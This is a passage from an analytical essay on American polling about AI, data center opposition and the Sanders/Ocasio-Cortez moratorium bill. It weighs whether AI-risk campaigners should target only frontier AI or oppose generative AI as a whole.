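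A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, however, suggests that some opposition to data centers may be partly about AI. Voters chose a ban on new data centers in their community over allowing them with no AI-specific rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was to allow them with "AI guardrails", only 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the guardrails. The guardrails included safety requirements, transparency rules and job protections such as retraining, but nothing about electricity, water or noise. At least 19% of voters therefore gave up the ban when offered rules on AI alone, though some could have taken "guardrails" to cover local problems too.

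Even with AI rules, 38% of voters still wanted to block a data center in their community, while 21% of the same sample chose a ban on more powerful AI over mandatory standards. At least 17% therefore supported the local ban but did not choose to ban more powerful AI. A likely reason is concern about the building itself.

The AI Policy Institute overstates how acceptable regulated data centers are when it reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a data center with guardrails. The question's only alternative was a data center without AI rules. When a ban was an option, 54% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats chose guardrails, and Democrats were evenly split between guardrails and a ban.

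An October poll also found that AI companies could weaken support for statewide moratoriums by agreeing to pay for their data centers' electricity and limit environmental harm (Chalfant (2026), *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*). Only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), so most must be reacting to what they have heard, to wider effects such as electricity prices, or to AI itself.

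### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of AI data centers nationwide. The moratorium would last until the country had strong safeguards, including rules to ensure that AI is safe and effective, according to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The rules would also have to ensure that society shares the wealth AI creates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the newspaper that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

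Polls show more support than opposition for the general idea of a moratorium. Heatmap reports that Democrats backed a national moratorium by 66% to 19%, independents by 58% to 21% and Republicans by 55% to 28%. In the poll that Axios reported in June, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers, 16% opposed one and 27% neither supported nor opposed it. Neither poll tested the bill's full terms, and a respondent worried only about electricity prices could support a moratorium without caring whether Congress regulates AI.

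The bill can appeal to both kinds of campaigner because it would slow the growth of all generative AI and could delay frontier models that need new computing capacity. But it would leave existing data centers running, so a person could support it and keep using a chatbot every day.

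## Whether a narrow or a broad message fits these opinions

The polls fit a campaign against frontier AI alone better than one against all generative AI. But few Americans think about AI when they vote, and warnings about jobs and children seem to move them more than warnings about human extinction.

### Demands and reasons

Campaigners have to decide what to demand and what reasons to give for it, and they can be narrow or broad about either. The table gives an example of each combination:

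| | Narrow reason: losing control of AI | Broad reasons: jobs, children, fakes and more |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow demand: limit frontier AI** | Ban superintelligence, because nobody knows how to control it | Pause frontier AI, because each new model threatens more jobs |
| **Broad demand: oppose generative AI** | Boycott chatbots, because subscriptions help pay for superintelligence | Reject chatbots and image tools, because they replace workers, harm children and spread fakes |

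Knowing why people worry about AI isn't enough to tell what they want done about it. For example, a mother who worries about her son's chatbot may want an age limit, a safer chatbot or no chatbots at all.

### The argument for a broad message

The case for opposing all generative AI can be put in three steps:

1. People feel most strongly about jobs, children and fakes.
2. Campaigners should start from what people already feel.
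3. Campaigners should therefore oppose generative AI as a whole.

Some activists who mainly fear frontier AI accept the first two steps, at least for jobs and children. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but talk of jobs, surveillance, children and data centers could. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, fears extinction most, yet wants the movement to "run full speed ahead towards people who are concerned about their kids". Neither concludes that people should give up generative AI.

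The best evidence for the first step is a message test from October 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or does similarly permanent damage). Respondents saw four random messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times.

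Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next. Respondents more often picked the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk came last.

This method ranks the six themes, so one has to come last even if all six would persuade people. The researchers measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone later signed a petition. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

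Three messages are also not much evidence for judging a theme. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score, and without it respondents picked that theme as best about as often as worst. A different set of warnings about extinction might have done better or worse. The paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". Existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups.

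The authors have a stake in the question. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which was already researching how to mobilize the public on AI risk, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. The test supports the strategy they recommend. But they write that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail.

Their ranking mixes concerns about existing tools with concerns about frontier AI. Weapons of mass destruction, a danger people usually associate with frontier AI, scored higher than inequality and mental health, which are concerns about tools already in use. The authors suspect that news about global security raised the score. Still, campaigners against frontier AI may do better with a specific danger than with extinction in general. The test had no theme on deepfakes or AI art, so it doesn't support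 the claim that fakes would mobilize people.

### Whether people rank jobs above human control

Other polls don't show jobs ahead of human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about 8 in 10 adults gave a high rating to human control of AI, and about 8 in 10 did so for protecting workers. Respondents rated each priority separately, so the poll can't show which they would put first, but it undercuts the idea that people care about their jobs and not about losing control of AI.

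Seismic's own polling supports the same conclusion. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In AIPI's September 2023 poll, more voters wanted to focus on powerful unknown threats than on weaker known ones.

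These results can be consistent because the questions differ. AP-NORC asked what the government should do, while the message test was about what would get respondents to act. A person can think the government should control powerful AI and still be more likely to sign a petition about layoffs. If so, jobs and children are good reasons for campaigners to lead with, whatever restrictions they demand.

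### From worries to opposing the technology

People may feel most strongly about jobs, children and fakes, but most seem to want limits on particular uses of generative AI while they keep using the tools. Those worries would justify a campaign against all generative AI only if people also wanted to get rid of the technology behind them.

Use has also grown quickly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, while the share who use it daily rose from 14% to 21%. The share who never use it at work fell from 58% to 45%. But Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that opinions of AI had worsened as use rose, and Gottfried and colleagues found that more adults expect AI to affect them negatively than positively.

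Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, regularly uses AI to create assignments, but she also wants the government to regulate it and worries about its effects on children. She could probably be persuaded to support a campaign for child safety rules, but a campaign against generative AI would ask her to give up something she uses at work.

Supporters of the broad message can reasonably reply that people sometimes use a thing they would rather nobody had. A student may rely on a chatbot because classmates do, and an employee may use one because the boss insists. Neither would quit alone, but both might vote for a ban that applied to everyone. Figures on use can't rule this out. However, about a quarter of adults in the Wisconsin survey said it is wrong to create AI, which suggests that people who would support such a ban are a minority.

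A quarter of adults is still enough people to sustain a boycott or fill a protest march. Campaigners who want to build a committed movement may care more about them than about the median voter. To pass a law against generative AI, though, campaigners would have to persuade many more people.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who wrote the message test, also avoid a broad demand. They want campaigners to use worries about jobs and children to win safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules. Those measures would apply to both existing tools and frontier AI, and people could keep their chatbots.

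### The argument for a narrow message

Campaigners who target only frontier AI can point out that majorities in both parties support binding limits on it, and that users would not have to give up any tool they already have. Both points are well supported. The weakness of this message is that the issue has low salience, meaning it matters little to people when nobody is asking them about it.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI. Worry may have spread since then, as half of adults told Rutgers in July 2026 that they were worried, though the questions differed. But AI still barely registers when people weigh it against everything else:

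- **The country's biggest problem:** Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series has no separate category for AI. The closest one, the advancement of computers and technology, drew 1% or less from April to September 2026.
- **What candidates should discuss:** Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports that 29% of registered voters named an economic issue in July. AI was not among the answers that at least 4% gave.
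- **What decided votes:** Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that AI came last in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal after the November midterms, at 1%.

Questions that allow only one answer don't record second and third concerns. Some people who name the economy may be thinking of AI and jobs, but most probably aren't. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 midterm voters called the economy the top issue, and that most voters were concerned about the price of gas and groceries.

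Low salience matters because politicians can ignore a majority whose votes don't depend on the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public pays little attention, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. Senior congressional staff seem aware that AI gets little attention. In a survey in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of them expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

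All of this counts against a broad message too, since the polls asked about AI or technology in general. The dispute is over which message could make more people care, and the local votes on data centers are the most encouraging evidence for either side. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests in November. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. These people did vote on something connected to AI when it affected their own area. But the contests took place where data centers were already a local issue, and many voters were probably thinking of electricity and water.

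Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, also ran focus groups on data centers. When he told participants that data centers help run services such as GPS and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine and asked, "Why do we need more data centers?" That is close to the thinking behind a pause on frontier AI, which would let people keep the technology they have while companies stop building the next version. A few remarks in focus groups can't show how common this view is, but a pollster could easily test it.

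Some supporters of a narrow message doubt that they need a mass movement. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that the strongest assets of people worried about AI safety are the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He fears that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. McCoy answers that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that whichever organized groups take part will shape the law.

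The salience figures support McCoy's position, because vague support puts little pressure on Congress. The AI industry is also organized. Mills reports that Leading the Future, a political network funded by technology investors, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025. By contrast, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer.

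### A narrow demand with many reasons

PauseAI US, a campaign group, combines a narrow demand with broad reasons. It wants to pause the training of frontier AI and welcomes anyone who agrees, whatever their reason. Its members include artists angry about copyright, actors who want to protect their digital likenesses, climate activists, and people who fear human extinction, as most of its leaders do. The leaders argue that members don't need to agree on which danger is worst, because stopping more powerful models would help with all of them.

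That argument works for harms that grow as AI becomes more capable, such as job losses, but less well for harms that existing tools already cause. A pause on training would leave today's image generators online, so an illustrator who joined over copyright would still be competing with them.

The combination still fits public opinion well. Campaigners can lead with jobs and children, the reasons that did best in the message test, without asking anyone to stop using a chatbot. Demanding mandatory standards, which most voters chose over a temporary ban, would fit the polls even better.

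One objection is that a campaign with so many reasons will blur its message. Leicht worries that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction risk, and that popular causes such as data center moratoriums don't necessarily make good policy. PauseAI US can reply that it has many reasons but only one demand. That helps, but lawmakers can still address those reasons without meeting the demand. If Congress sets an age limit for chatbots, many worried parents may feel they have won and stop campaigning. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say campaigners would have to deliberately link everyday harms to wider reforms.

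Critics can also object that such a campaign misrepresents its leaders' motives. Sherman says openly that extinction is his main concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Someone who joined to protect jobs might feel used on learning this, and opponents would readily point it out. Transformer notes that the investor Marc Andreessen has already dismissed efforts to warn the public about AI as "propaganda".

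Campaigners can answer much of this objection by being open about their concerns. The leaders of PauseAI US say publicly what they fear most, and a person can sincerely worry about both extinction and unemployment. The objection is stronger against campaigners who talk about jobs only because that message tested well.

### Whether a mass movement would split the parties

Another argument against a mass movement, whether narrow or broad, is that it would make AI a partisan issue. A movement needs politicians to champion it, and if most of them come from one party, voters in the other may turn against the cause because of who supports it. A majority that now includes both parties could then shrink to half the country. This risk is real because Senator Sanders is a lead sponsor of both the superintelligence ban and the data center moratorium.

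So far neither party has a clear advantage on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agree with neither party on AI policy. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on the subject. According to Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told a panel that Democrats and Republicans voted much alike in the places that passed data center restrictions.

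Two polls suggest that this could change. In late May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, according to Ortutay and Sanders, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The polls used different panels and wording, which may explain part of the difference. Some Republicans may also have followed President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI development. If they did, avoiding a mass movement would not keep the issue out of party politics.

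The reasons a campaign gives could make a partisan split more or less likely. In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans said human control and protecting workers were important. Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, and Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries such as China. In the message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaign that leads with jobs and human control is therefore more likely to keep both parties' voters than one that leads with the environment.
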